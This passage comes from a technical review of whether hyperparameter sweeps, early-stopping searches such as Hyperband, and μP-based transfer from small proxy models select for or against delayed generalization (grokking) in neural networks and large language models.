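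On arithmetic tasks, late generalization often brings no advantage that a sweep could detect. Notsawo and colleagues trained a small network on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 97. They tried three kinds of penalty, including weight decay, and weakening any of them delayed generalization. Once two configurations reach 100 percent validation accuracy, a sweep scored on accuracy ranks them equally and may keep the one that took fifty times as long. Scoring on validation loss might still separate them, but it could favour either one.

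### Settings that the sweep leaves out

The sweeps so far varied only the strength of a penalty, and some of the delays they favour would disappear in a wider search. Xu and colleagues note that gradient descent with no weight decay, started from zero weights, reaches a solution close to that of ridge regression with small weight decay. In the two-weight model, starting v at zero removes the delay entirely. If λ is also 0, the test error falls as fast as the training error and does not level off above zero. This configuration beats every entry in the table at every budget, so any sweep that included it would keep it.

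This supports the claim that tuning removes delays. The trade-off between speed and final error existed only because the sweep held the starting weights fixed at a poor value. Deep networks cannot start with all their weights at zero, because the layers would pass no useful signal to one another and training would stall. But they can start with small weights, and developers who tune the initialization or keep a sensible default get much of the same benefit.

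Notsawo and colleagues give an example where the missing setting is the kind of penalty. When they used weight decay instead of the ℓ1 penalty to recover the list of 100 numbers, the error dropped abruptly late in training but never became small. Weight decay shrinks all the numbers together without singling out the five that matter. They proved that, with fewer measurements than numbers, weight decay generally cannot recover the true list at any strength. A sweep over weight decay alone would select the best of several settings that all fail, and the abrupt drop in error might look like grokking.

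More weight decay can also lengthen the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that sorts examples into two classes. One useful input always indicates the right class but is very faint, while the other inputs are much stronger but contain no information about the class. The model quickly fits most of its training labels using accidental patterns in the irrelevant inputs, but learns to rely on the useful one only slowly. Weight decay hinders this slower learning, so increasing it makes the model generalize later, and beyond a certain strength the model never reaches the target accuracy.

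In one experiment, they used 400 examples and 360 irrelevant inputs, made the useful input a hundredth as strong as the others, and set a target of 95 percent test accuracy. The model reached the target without weight decay but not at λ = 0.001. Their formula puts the limit at about λ = 0.00017. If the useful input starts with a hundredth of its correct influence on the answer, the formula predicts generalization after about 3,100 units of time without weight decay and 3,900 at λ = 0.0001. (Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.)

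A sweep over weight decay λ would therefore keep λ = 0, which gives both the earliest generalization and the highest final accuracy. Choosing by final score does select against delay in this model. But the run with λ = 0 still generalizes late, because most of the delay comes from how weak the useful input is. Halving its strength doubles the time to generalize. Rescaling all the inputs to the same strength, a routine step in preparing data, would probably remove most of the delay, but a sweep over weight decay does not include that change.

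Whether a sweep selects for or against delay depends on how generalization time and final error are related among the configurations that finish in time. The relation is positive in some models and negative in others, and it can change when the developer adds another setting to the sweep. "Well tuned" means that a configuration scored better than the alternatives the developer tried, by the chosen measure and at the chosen budget, which is too weak a guarantee to support the sceptical argument.

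### Plentiful data as a rival explanation

Large language models might generalize without a delay for a reason other than tuning. Researchers usually produce grokking by training a network on a small dataset for hundreds or thousands of epochs, which gives it time to memorize every example. Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text, most of which is used only once or a few times. If that is why they don't grok, they wouldn't grok with mediocre hyperparameters either.

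When the network sees each example exactly once, its data are in effect unlimited, the case in which Kumar and colleagues noted that grokking is impossible. Before each step, the network has never seen the examples in the next batch, so its average error on that batch estimates its error on unseen data. Bad settings can still make learning slow, and a skill can still appear late and suddenly, but it appears on the usual training curve and the validation curve at about the same time. (The network may do slightly better on examples it has already seen, which that training curve does not measure.)

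Such a run contains no delay for tuning to remove. This is less clear when a developer fine-tunes a finished model on a small dataset, because fine-tuning often involves several passes over the same examples. The dataset may be small enough for hyperparameters to affect whether generalization is delayed, even if the original training run was too large to show a delay.

More training data can remove delays well before this limit. Liu and colleagues derived an approximate theory of how their addition network arranges the numbers 0 to 9. It predicts that training data with less than about 40 percent of the sums usually do not determine a regular arrangement, so the network is unlikely to generalize however long it trains. Above that point, more sums should let the network form the arrangement sooner. The networks they trained followed this trend, though not the exact values predicted. Liu and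 colleagues also mention an earlier project in which a network learned arithmetic from pictures of digits without grokking, which they attribute to abundant training data but did not test.

Jeffares and van der Schaar survey evidence that grokking occurs in narrow settings, mostly on small algorithmic datasets and elsewhere usually only with greatly enlarged initial weights. They also say that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic scenarios had failed up to 2025. That claim is disputed, since Xu and colleagues cite three papers as reports of grokking in large language models.

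None of this evidence separates the effect of tuning from the effect of training on more data. Large models differ from the usual grokking experiments in both respects, and so does the MNIST example on which the sceptical argument relies. Ordinary MNIST training might not show grokking because people have tuned it for years, or because it includes the 59,000 images that Liu and colleagues left out when they made a network grok on digits.

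The two-weight model is an example of how easily tuning could get credit for an effect of the data. In the earlier variant, whose training examples contain a little information about v, the model generalizes within about 230 steps at all three values of λ. The sweep keeps λ = 0.001 at every budget in the table because that value has the smallest lasting error. The developer sees no noticeable delay in the tuned model and might well conclude that tuning removed it. But the same value of λ had the longest delay when the training examples contained no information about v.

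### An experiment to separate tuning from data

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the data and the settings independently. The table shows, for each explanation, the results to expect if it alone were sufficient.

| Training data | Settings | If tuning alone explains the absence of delays | If data alone explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples, many passes | Tuned | No delay | Delay |
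| Few examples, many passes | Untuned | Delay | Delay |
| Many examples, one pass | Tuned | No delay | No delay |
| Many examples, one pass | Untuned | Delay | No delay |

Only two of the rows distinguish the explanations, the one with few examples and tuned settings and the one with many examples and untuned settings. Existing experiments approximate both. With few examples, dropout removed the delay in the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on modular addition, which supports the tuning explanation. With the full set of film reviews, enlarging the initial weights did not produce a delay, which supports the data explanation. Either tuning or plentiful data may therefore be enough to prevent the delay in some cases, and large models may have both.

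The modular addition result is weaker evidence about ordinary sweeps, however, because Liu and colleagues were looking for settings that generalize quickly. A developer who scores only final accuracy might have kept a slower configuration that reached the same accuracy.

Sparse parity is a suitable task for a direct test. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network must tell whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is even or odd. Gning and Dohmatob cite earlier work in which two-layer networks grok on this task. A string with 40 positions allows more than a trillion possible inputs, so researchers could train the same network either on 1,000 examples repeated thousands of times or on new examples at every step, without changing the task.

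At each dataset size, researchers would train perhaps a hundred configurations drawn at random from the same wide range and record each one's delay, including those a sweep would discard. Training accuracy would have to be measured on examples the network had already seen, since accuracy on fresh ones is a validation score. The learning rate should stay constant during each run so that researchers could score the same runs at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. A learning rate that declines towards a planned end would require separate runs for each budget.

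If delays are absent because datasets are large, the typical delay across all configurations should shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. If they are absent because of tuning, the winning configurations should have much shorter delays than the typical configuration trained on the same amount of data. Comparing winners at different budgets would also show whether longer tuning allows configurations with longer delays to win, as it does in the two-weight model. Kataria's sweep suggests that an experiment of this size is feasible with small networks, but he trained each network on the same examples many times.

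## Searches that stop weak runs early

The sweeps described so far train every configuration for the whole tuning budget. Many searches save compute by scoring configurations partway through training and stopping the ones that are behind. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces one form of early stopping, called racing, to work from 1994. In racing, candidates run side by side, and the search stops any candidate as soon as there is enough statistical evidence against it.

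Early racing methods dealt with models that trained quickly but took a long time to test on a large validation set. An early score was the average error on part of that set, which is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average on all of it. With neural networks, training is the slow part, as *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) points out, so an early score comes from a partly trained network. Developers can measure that score perfectly and still learn little about the score the network would reach with more training.

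### Successive halving with 81 configurations

Successive halving gives every configuration a little training, drops the worst half, gives the rest more training, and repeats until one remains. Li and colleagues usually drop more than half. With a reduction factor of 3, each round keeps the best third and triples the training for each remaining configuration, so 81 configurations are reduced to 27, then 9, then 3, then 1.

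| Round | Configurations scored | Epochs of training when scored | Configurations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 1 |

If every run restarts from scratch, each round takes 81 epochs, for a total of 405, as many as five full-length runs. Training all 81 configurations to the end would take 6,561 epochs.

A configuration still at chance on the validation data can survive a round of this search only if the configurations above chance don't fill all the places. Round 1 eliminates it if at least 27 others are above chance after one epoch. If fewer are, random variation determines which of the configurations at chance get the remaining places. Round 2 eliminates it if at least nine others are above chance by epoch 3, and round 3 does so if at least three are by epoch 9. Round 4 has only one place, so a single other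 configuration above chance at epoch 27 is enough to eliminate it. If no configuration generalizes before epoch 9, each has a one-in-nine chance of surviving the first two rounds, regardless of how it would have performed later.

Suppose the maximum were changed from 81 epochs to a million steps, enough for the division run of Power and colleagues to generalize. The first three checks would come at about steps 12,000, 37,000 and 111,000. The run would be near chance at the first two and barely above it at the third.

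Scoring on validation loss would penalize delayed generalization even more. The division run's validation loss rose for about 100,000 steps, which happens when a network that has memorized its examples gives wrong answers to new ones with growing confidence. Its loss can then exceed that of a network that has learned nothing, and the search would rank it lower.

The two-weight model shows how much this changes the outcome of a search. Suppose the search covers 81 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, and each epoch in the table represents 1,000 steps. After 81,000 steps, λ = 0.001 has the lowest test error, so a sweep that trained every run to the end would select it. But at step 1,000 its error is still 0.82 and 60 other values have lower error, so successive halving drops it in round 1. Successive halving ends up with λ = 0.016, which generalizes after about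 1,500 steps instead of 23,000 but has a final error more than 200 times as high (0.00024 against 0.0000011). In this model, a long sweep scored at the end selects for delayed generalization, while successive halving selects strongly against it.

### How Hyperband hedges

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can try many configurations briefly or a few for longer, and successive halving doesn't help them choose. Li and colleagues introduced Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the two. Each run is called a bracket, and the brackets differ in how long a configuration trains before the first cut. With a maximum of 81 epochs and a reduction factor of 3, there are five brackets.

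| Configurations at the start | Epochs before the first cut | Configurations trained for all 81 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 81 (no cut) | 5 |

The last bracket is plain random search, so a slow configuration drawn there trains for the full 81 epochs. In the two-weight model, values of λ across about 37 percent of the range end with a lower error than λ = 0.016, so five random draws have roughly a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Hyperband returns the configuration with the lowest loss in any bracket, so it would usually return one of these slower ones. The odds are this good because only one setting varies. If a slow configuration is better only for a narrow combination of several settings, five draws will probably miss it.

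However, all the brackets share the same maximum budget, and Hyperband never trains a run beyond it. Li and colleagues also describe a version without a fixed maximum, which keeps doubling the budget and so would in principle eventually train long enough to cover any delay. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this version was competitive with other methods but did worse than the ordinary version within the compute they allowed.

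Li and colleagues model each configuration's loss as lying inside an envelope around its final value, which narrows as training continues. A search can tell two configurations apart once their envelopes no longer overlap. If training converges slowly, the envelopes stay wide, and they consider it reasonable to train a small number of configurations for longer. If quality shows early, they recommend trying as many configurations as possible by repeating the most aggressive bracket. They add that in a large search space, where full runs take a lot of compute, a search has no chance of finding a good configuration without aggressive stopping.

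In the Hyperband experiments, good configurations usually stood out early. When a small image network was tuned on MNIST, the best single bracket started with 27 configurations and made its first cut after three epochs, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On CIFAR-10 and a set of rotated digits, repeating the most aggressive bracket beat every other method tested by a wide margin. By the paper's formula, that bracket discards three-quarters of its configurations after about 120 of a possible 30,000 steps.

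A grokking run has an extremely wide envelope, meaning that its validation loss can stay far from its final value until late in training. Li and colleagues would then advise stopping fewer runs early, but a developer can follow that advice only if they know about the delay. A developer who has always stopped weak runs after 120 steps has no record of how those runs would have turned out.

### Short-horizon bias

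An early score can mislead even when no configuration memorizes anything. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues studied methods that tune the learning rate automatically by minimizing the loss a certain number of steps ahead. Such a method repeats those steps thousands of times, which limits it to looking a few hundred steps ahead. They found that this short horizon favours learning rates that are much too small.

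They explain the bias using a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point appears to jump around at random from step to step, much as a real network's gradient varies from batch to batch. In the bowl's steep directions, the weights soon reach the bottom and then bounce around it, and a smaller learning rate reduces the bouncing almost at once. In its nearly flat directions, the weights are still far from the bottom, and a smaller learning rate makes them take far longer to get there, but this delay isn't visible after only a few steps.

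An example with two directions shows this. The steep direction has curvature 1 and noise of variance 1, and the flat one has curvature 0.01 and no noise. Both runs start at the minimum along the steep direction and at a distance of 10 from it along the flat one. The table gives the average loss above the minimum. In the last column, both runs finish with 50 extra steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

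| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps and 50 more at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

A search that scored these runs after 10 steps would keep the smaller rate. After 1,000 steps the larger rate is only slightly ahead, but most of its remaining loss is rattling, which disappears once the developer lowers the rate. The run with the smaller rate still has most of its distance to cover. Wu and colleagues proved that looking one step ahead is optimal when there is only one direction, and the same holds when all directions have the same curvature and noise. Earlier work had shown that it is also optimal for a quadratic without noise. The bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature, which are normally present when training a neural network.

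In their experiments on real networks, looking 100 steps ahead gave learning rates that were too small "by multiple orders of magnitude". Looking 1,000 steps ahead did not reliably fix this, and training sometimes became extremely slow. These automatic tuners adjust the rate continuously, so they can move it much further than a sweep over a handful of sensible values would.

Early scoring may select for late generalization rather than against it. If no configuration generalizes before the first check, a search may keep the ones with small learning rates because they look better at that point, an effect called short-horizon bias. In ridge regression, and apparently in transformers, the wait for generalization is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so a learning rate a hundred times too small makes the wait a hundred times as long.

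### How often early scores are good enough

Developers stop runs early because it usually works. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tested one of the simplest possible rules. They trained 200 random configurations for one epoch each, then trained the best three for the full 100 epochs and kept the best of those. This takes 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training every configuration fully. They tested the rule on fully connected networks with four regression datasets and 13 classification datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to credit records.

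On most of these tasks, the final model was about as good as one chosen after full training, though the difference was statistically significant on at least four of the classification tasks. Egele and colleagues also varied the number of epochs before the cut and compared the results with those of a version of successive halving. The fixed cut gave better trade-offs between compute and accuracy on 16 of the 17 tasks.

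A search that discards every slow-starting configuration can still find one of the best, even if learning curves often cross, as long as some of the best configurations start well. Egele and colleagues plot 500 curves per task and observe that some of the eventual best configurations are already among the best after one epoch. They do not count how often the curves cross, so any number of slow starters could have done equally well in the end. The search would still lose nothing by discarding them.

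The search space also made early discarding easier because it included learning rates from 0.00001 to 10 and networks that start with all their weights at zero. On three of the classification tasks, about 80 percent of the configurations ended up worse than a model that always gives the most common answer. One epoch is enough to spot most of those. Developers who start from sensible defaults mostly have to choose between configurations that all work, which is harder.

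For grokking, the more serious limit is that full training lasted only 100 epochs. In the division run, 100 epochs is about 900 steps, roughly a thousandth of the number the network needed to generalize. An experiment of this design would record such a configuration as a failure both after one epoch and at the end of training, and would count the two results as agreeing.

In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) looked for settings that work on many tasks. They assembled 1,162 small tasks, trained thousands of configurations on each for 10,000 steps, and built an ordered list of configurations to try on a new problem. The first entry is the configuration with the best average score, and each later entry is the configuration that most improves on the best result so far. They scored a run by its average validation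 loss over all 10,000 steps, which penalizes runs that improve late. Scoring by the lowest loss reached gave similar results, which suggests that few of their configurations started badly and finished very well.

The list transferred to much larger problems. On a transformer language model with 53 million weights, trained for 100,000 steps, it gave better results than tuning the learning rate alone. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, finding a configuration that beat the standard recipe took 67 attempts. Settings chosen on 10,000-step runs were therefore useful at ten times that length. But Metz and colleagues chose among the listed configurations by their validation scores on the large problem itself, so the short runs only had to supply a good shortlist.

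### A language-model setting that pays off late

Early scores favour the wrong value for at least one language model setting, the length of the warmup. Developers usually begin training with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, varied its length in models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters, each trained for 128,000 steps. They held the learning rate constant after the warmup so they could score a single run at many points.

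At high peak learning rates, runs with longer warmups started worse but ended better. In the 60-million-parameter model with a peak of 0.005, the best warmup tested was 768 steps when runs were scored at step 8,000, 4,000 steps when scored at 32,000, and 30,000 steps when scored at 128,000. The best runs overall for the three model sizes used warmups of 30,000, 50,000 and 40,000 steps, which were 23 to 39 percent of the whole run. At low peak rates, short warmups were best throughout training.

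Topollai and Choromanska explain the pattern with a noiseless quadratic loss. In a direction of curvature h, one step at learning rate η multiplies the loss by (1 − ηh)². If ηh is 1.99 at the peak rate, each step there removes only 2 percent of the loss, because the weight jumps across the valley to almost the same height on the other side. During warmup, ηh passes through every value from 0 to 1.99, including those near 1, where a step removes nearly all the loss. On average, a warmup step removes about 87 percent. In a flat direction, where ηh is 0.02 at the peak rate, a warmup step reduces the loss only about half as much as a step at the peak. A long warmup therefore slows progress in the flat directions but removes error that would otherwise remain in the steep ones.

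They turned this into a formula for the loss as a function of warmup length W and training horizon T:

L(W, T) = L∞ + A(T − W/2)^(−p) + K(T − W/2)^(−q) (W + w₀)^(−s)

L∞ is the loss that endless training would approach. The second term represents lost progress and grows with W, while the last represents lingering error and shrinks as W increases. The small constant w₀ keeps the formula finite when there is no warmup. For each model size and peak rate, the researchers fitted the other constants to scores from the first 32,000 steps, then used the formula to choose a warmup for a run of 128,000 steps. The next table gives each method's regret, which is how much higher its loss was than the loss with the best warmup tested, averaged over 33 combinations of model size and peak rate.

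| How the warmup was chosen | Regret at 128,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Formula fitted to the losses | 0.0031 |
| Formula fitted to differences between losses | 0.0026 |
| Same number of steps as the leader at 32,000 | 0.0039 |
| Same fraction of the run as the leader at 32,000 | 0.0021 |
| Always about 1,000 steps | 0.0136 |
| Always about 10 percent of the run | 0.0117 |

Keeping the early leader led to little regret, about one-fortieth of the 0.158 gap between the best 60-million and 100-million models. Stretching the leader's warmup in proportion to the run's length did better than either version of the formula. The formula was more useful when there were few runs. With only three warmup lengths observed up to step 32,000, its average regret over four later horizons was 0.0025, compared with 0.0076 for keeping the leader's warmup.

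So a search that picks a winner at a quarter of the full length can pick the wrong warmup and still end up with nearly the best loss, partly because the average includes low peak rates, where the best warmup hardly changes. The choice of warmup mattered more in longer runs. In one experiment, Topollai and Choromanska trained a 100-million-parameter model for a million steps with a peak rate of 0.005. The formula used the first 50,000 steps of three runs to predict a best warmup of 451,000 steps, which gave a loss of 3.303, compared with 3.322 for a warmup of 1,000 steps.

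These runs show that the ranking of language-model configurations can reverse late in training, and that a developer can sometimes predict the reversal. They are not examples of delayed generalization, however. The 128,000-step runs used about 17 billion tokens from a collection eleven times as large, so they repeated little text.

### Forecasting a run that has not generalized

Doing the same for a grokking run is much harder. Topollai and Choromanska's formula could be fitted to early losses because the validation losses were already changing by step 32,000 and the differences between warmups followed a trend. A grokking run's validation accuracy is flat for most of its length, so any smooth curve fitted to the early part would stay flat. Fitting the validation loss might be worse, because a curve fitted while the loss was rising would predict that further training does harm.

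Egele and colleagues tested two methods that extrapolate learning curves to decide which runs to stop, and both had trouble even with ordinary curves. Requiring the methods to be 95 percent sure before stopping a run, rather than 50 percent, made surprisingly little difference, which the researchers took as a sign that the forecasts were overconfident. Even at the 95 percent threshold, one method sometimes produced a worse model than full training did.

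The two-weight model is an exception because its test error falls steadily throughout the delay, which makes a forecast possible. At λ = 0.001 its test error is 0.82 after 1,000 steps and 0.67 after 2,000. A developer who assumed that the error would keep shrinking by the same proportion every 1,000 steps would correctly predict that it falls below 0.01 at about step 23,000. To make a similar forecast for a real network, the developer would have to find some other quantity that changes while validation accuracy stays flat.

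The weight norm is one candidate for predicting delayed generalization, since it decreased between memorization and generalization in the transformers of Truong and colleagues. To use it, a developer would need to know in advance the norm at which the network generalizes, which usually requires having seen a similar run finish. The signal also fails for the networks of Kumar and colleagues that grokked without weight decay, because their norm rose.

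Only some hyperparameters lead to grokking, and finding them is slow if every trial has to run until it generalizes. To speed up the search, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked for early signs of grokking in *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens* (2023). They report that certain oscillations in the learning curve during the first epochs indicate that a network will grok if training continues for much longer. They detect these oscillations with a Fourier transform, which splits the curve into waves of different frequencies, and measure the strength of the slow waves.

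A search would have to look for this signal deliberately, and ordinary practice favors runs without it. Egele and colleagues noticed that their best configurations oscillated much less than their worst ones, and they regard this as a reason to discard aggressively. A developer who applied that lesson from ordinary datasets to a task that groks could discard the oscillating runs that Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues would keep.

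Even if a developer could reliably predict that a run would generalize late, they would keep it only if no other run had generalized yet, or if they expected it to reach a lower final error, as in the recovery experiments of Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau.

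## How settings for the largest runs are chosen from small models

A search that stops weak runs early still trains many configurations of the same network. Developers can't search this way at the largest scale because each additional run would cost about as much as the first. The objection that no sweep can discard a large run that generalizes late rests on this limit.

### Why developers do not sweep their largest runs

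In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers wrote that for very large training runs "it is not feasible to do extensive model-specific tuning". Instead they built training methods that behave predictably across scales, and forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. For the final loss they used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute used in training, and the smaller models supply the values of a, b and c. They made this forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at its partial results, and it proved accurate. Such a forecast gives some protection against bad settings, since a run that ends far above its predicted loss probably has something wrong with it. But it can't show whether other settings would have done better.

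Other researchers also describe tuning the largest models directly as impractical. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, call extensive tuning of the largest runs "economically infeasible". Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, call it "typically impractical". Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a post about joint work with OpenAI, presents a way to tune networks that are "too expensive to train more than once".

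The usual solution is hyperparameter transfer, in which developers run sweeps on small proxy models and use the best settings to compute those for the large run. They can either rescale the network so that the best settings hardly change with its size, or fit a formula to how the best settings change with size.

Most companies don't publish which method they use. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's training method, though its report cites a paper on the rescaling approach, known as μP (maximal update parametrization). *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon and Cohere among the teams that have used variants of μP for language models with published training recipes. It also says that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, and that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest it used μP.

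### How μP keeps the best learning rate in place

In a network set up in the standard way, the best learning rate depends on its width, meaning the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. When they used the narrowest network's best rate in the widest one, training went very badly or diverged.

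They explain the problem with a toy network that has one input, n hidden units and one output. Its weights are two lists of n numbers, U for the first layer and V for the second. For an input of 1, the output is V·U, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the standard setup, the entries of U start at a typical size of 1 and those of V at 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θV to U and θU to V, where θ depends on the training example. Leaving out a term that does not grow with n, the step changes the output by

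θ(U·U + V·V) ≈ θ(n + 1)

The same learning rate therefore moves the output about 100 times as far at width 10,000 as at width 100. Dividing the learning rate by n would fix this, but the change in U would then contribute only θ/n to the output. A very wide network would do nearly all its learning in V, and its first layer would barely change. Kumar and colleagues linked this behavior, called lazy training, to delayed generalization.

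With μP, each layer gets its own learning rate. The entries of V start at a typical size of 1/n, the learning rate for V is divided by n, and the learning rate for U is multiplied by n. The change in the output becomes

θ(U·U/n + nV·V) ≈ 2θ

at every width, and each layer contributes half of it. A learning rate that suits a narrow network should therefore suit a wide one too. More generally, as a network under μP gets wider, its training approaches a fixed limiting course, and two networks that are both close to the limit have nearly the same best settings.

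Transformers need different factors because they are usually trained with Adam or AdamW, which normalize the size of each weight change. These rules apply when the width grows by a factor of m:

| Weights | Variance of the initial values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer (embedding) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by m | Divided by m |
| Output layer | Divided by m² | Divided by m |

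There is also a small change to the scaling of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text.

In the resulting method, μTransfer, the developer sets up the large model in μP, tunes a smaller version of it, and copies the best settings to the large model. In the best-known demonstration, Yang and colleagues tuned a proxy with 40 million parameters (weights) and copied its settings to a model with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the search used 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model once.

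Beating a published model shows that the copied settings were good, but only a sweep at 6.7 billion parameters could show that they were the best for that size. Yang and colleagues ran such sweeps on networks that took less compute to train, including transformers up to a width of 8,192, and the best learning rate stayed about the same under μP.

Yang and colleagues list dropout and weight decay, two regularization methods that discourage overfitting, among the settings that do not transfer. They judge transfer mainly by training loss, which in their experiments was a good guide to the loss on unseen data. They warn that μTransfer may not be enough where performance on unseen data depends on regularization, for example when fine-tuning on a small dataset. The original method therefore does not cover weight decay, the setting that most affected the delay in many of the small-network experiments.

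### Fitting a formula to small sweeps

In the fitting method, the developer trains models at several scales, trying a handful of learning rates at each, and plots the final validation loss against the logarithm of the learning rate. The points for each scale lie close to a parabola, whose lowest point gives an estimate of the best rate at that scale. The developer then fits a formula to these estimates and extends it to the large run.

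Bjorck and colleagues did this for the training horizon, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a run. Over more than 250 runs, they trained models with 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters and fitted

η*(D) = BD^(−β)

where η* is the best learning rate, D is the number of tokens, and B and β are constants. For the smallest model, the best rate was 0.00154 with 25 billion tokens, 0.00098 with 50 billion and 0.00061 with 100 billion. A formula fitted to these three values predicted 0.00024 for 400 billion tokens, and the sweep at that length gave 0.00021. Across the longer runs, the predictions were off by 10 to 15 percent. Using the best rate for 100 billion tokens in a run of 800 billion would have been off by more than 250 percent.

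For models with at least 760 million parameters, they combined size and horizon in one formula. With N as the number of parameters and both N and D in billions, it is

η*(N, D) = 0.00155 N^(−0.23) D^(−0.32)

Zhou, Xing and colleagues later fitted exponents of −0.22 and −0.35 in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). The agreement with Bjorck and colleagues is encouraging because the two groups trained differently. Bjorck and colleagues used ordinary transformers and gradually lowered the learning rate during each run. Zhou and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, and held the learning rate constant after the warmup.

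Zhou and colleagues also reduced the compute needed for the sweeps. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens each, and tried seven learning rates. Because the learning rate was constant, they could use the loss from many points in each run. They fitted a smooth curve, L₀ + AD^(−γ), to the loss as a function of the number of training tokens, D. They then extended the curve to 500 billion tokens to estimate the best learning rate at that length without training any of the small models for that long. Like other smooth forecasts, this one would miss a late drop in the loss, and if such drops affected some learning rates more than others, the method might choose the wrong rate.

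### Corrections for longer runs

A large model usually trains on far more tokens than the small models used to tune it, and μP on its own doesn't correct for this. When Bjorck and colleagues trained their smallest model under μP, its best learning rate still fell as they increased training from 25 to 100 billion tokens. Developers can easily miss this effect if they only compare models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens.

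Meta may have trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, released in 2023, with too high a learning rate for the length of the run. Bjorck and colleagues trained models of the same design on up to 100 billion tokens, then extrapolated the best learning rate to 1 trillion. They got 0.000115, while Meta had used 0.0003, more than two and a half times as much. Their estimate is a tenfold extrapolation, not a direct test. If it's right, a sweep at full length would probably have rejected Meta's learning rate.

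A simpler rule comes from Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. They found that when a run is k times as long, the best learning rate is about 1/√k times as high. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, derived the same rule from a theoretical bound on how close training gets to a minimum. Apart from a noise term that does not depend on the learning rate η, the bound after K steps is approximately

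C₁/(ηK) + C₃η

where C₁ and C₃ are constants. The left term is the progress still to be made, which larger steps reduce. The right term is the error that large steps cause. The sum is smallest at η = √(C₁/(C₃K)), so a run with 100 times as many steps should use a tenth of the learning rate. The rule holds for a fixed batch size.

For 100 times as many tokens, the combined formula of Bjorck and colleagues would cut the learning rate only to about 23 percent of its original value. The rules may differ partly because of model size, since Bjorck and colleagues found steeper declines in small models, with exponents up to about 0.7. A developer who tunes on a small, short run and extrapolates a long way could still get quite different settings depending on the rule.

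The best times to lower the learning rate also depend on the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided training into 16 intervals and tried 4,842 schedules in which the learning rate could stay the same or drop after each interval. Across five training lengths, the best schedule for a shorter run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. A developer therefore can't find a good schedule for a long run by extending the best schedule for a short one.

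Mlodozeniec and colleagues combined their horizon rule with rules for width, depth and batch size, and also applied them to weight decay. The table gives the main rules for a transformer's hidden layers.

| Change from proxy to large run | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ |
|---|---|---|
| Width multiplied by m | Divided by m | Multiplied by m |
| Batch size multiplied by b, same number of tokens | Multiplied by √b | Multiplied by √b |
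| Number of tokens multiplied by k, same batch size | Divided by √k | Divided by √k |

Each rule keeps ηλ times the number of training steps constant, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by the same proportion over the large run as over the proxy run.

They tuned a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens and transferred the settings to a run with about 420 times the compute (1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens). They scored every run by its final validation loss. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one type of learning-rate schedule, and they suggest that the horizon rule might change with a different schedule.

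### Why wide models need more weight decay

Under the width rule for weight decay, a model four times as wide gets four times the λ. In standard AdamW, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step. When width grows by a factor of m, μP divides η by m, so λ must be multiplied by m to keep the shrinkage constant. This amounts to using "independent" weight decay, in which the shrinkage per step does not depend on the learning rate.

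Kosson and colleagues trained language models with the Llama architecture, up to about 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens. Under μP, the best learning rate transferred well from narrow to wide models with independent weight decay but poorly with standard weight decay. Earlier studies had also found that μP needed independent weight decay, but μP's theory did not explain why.

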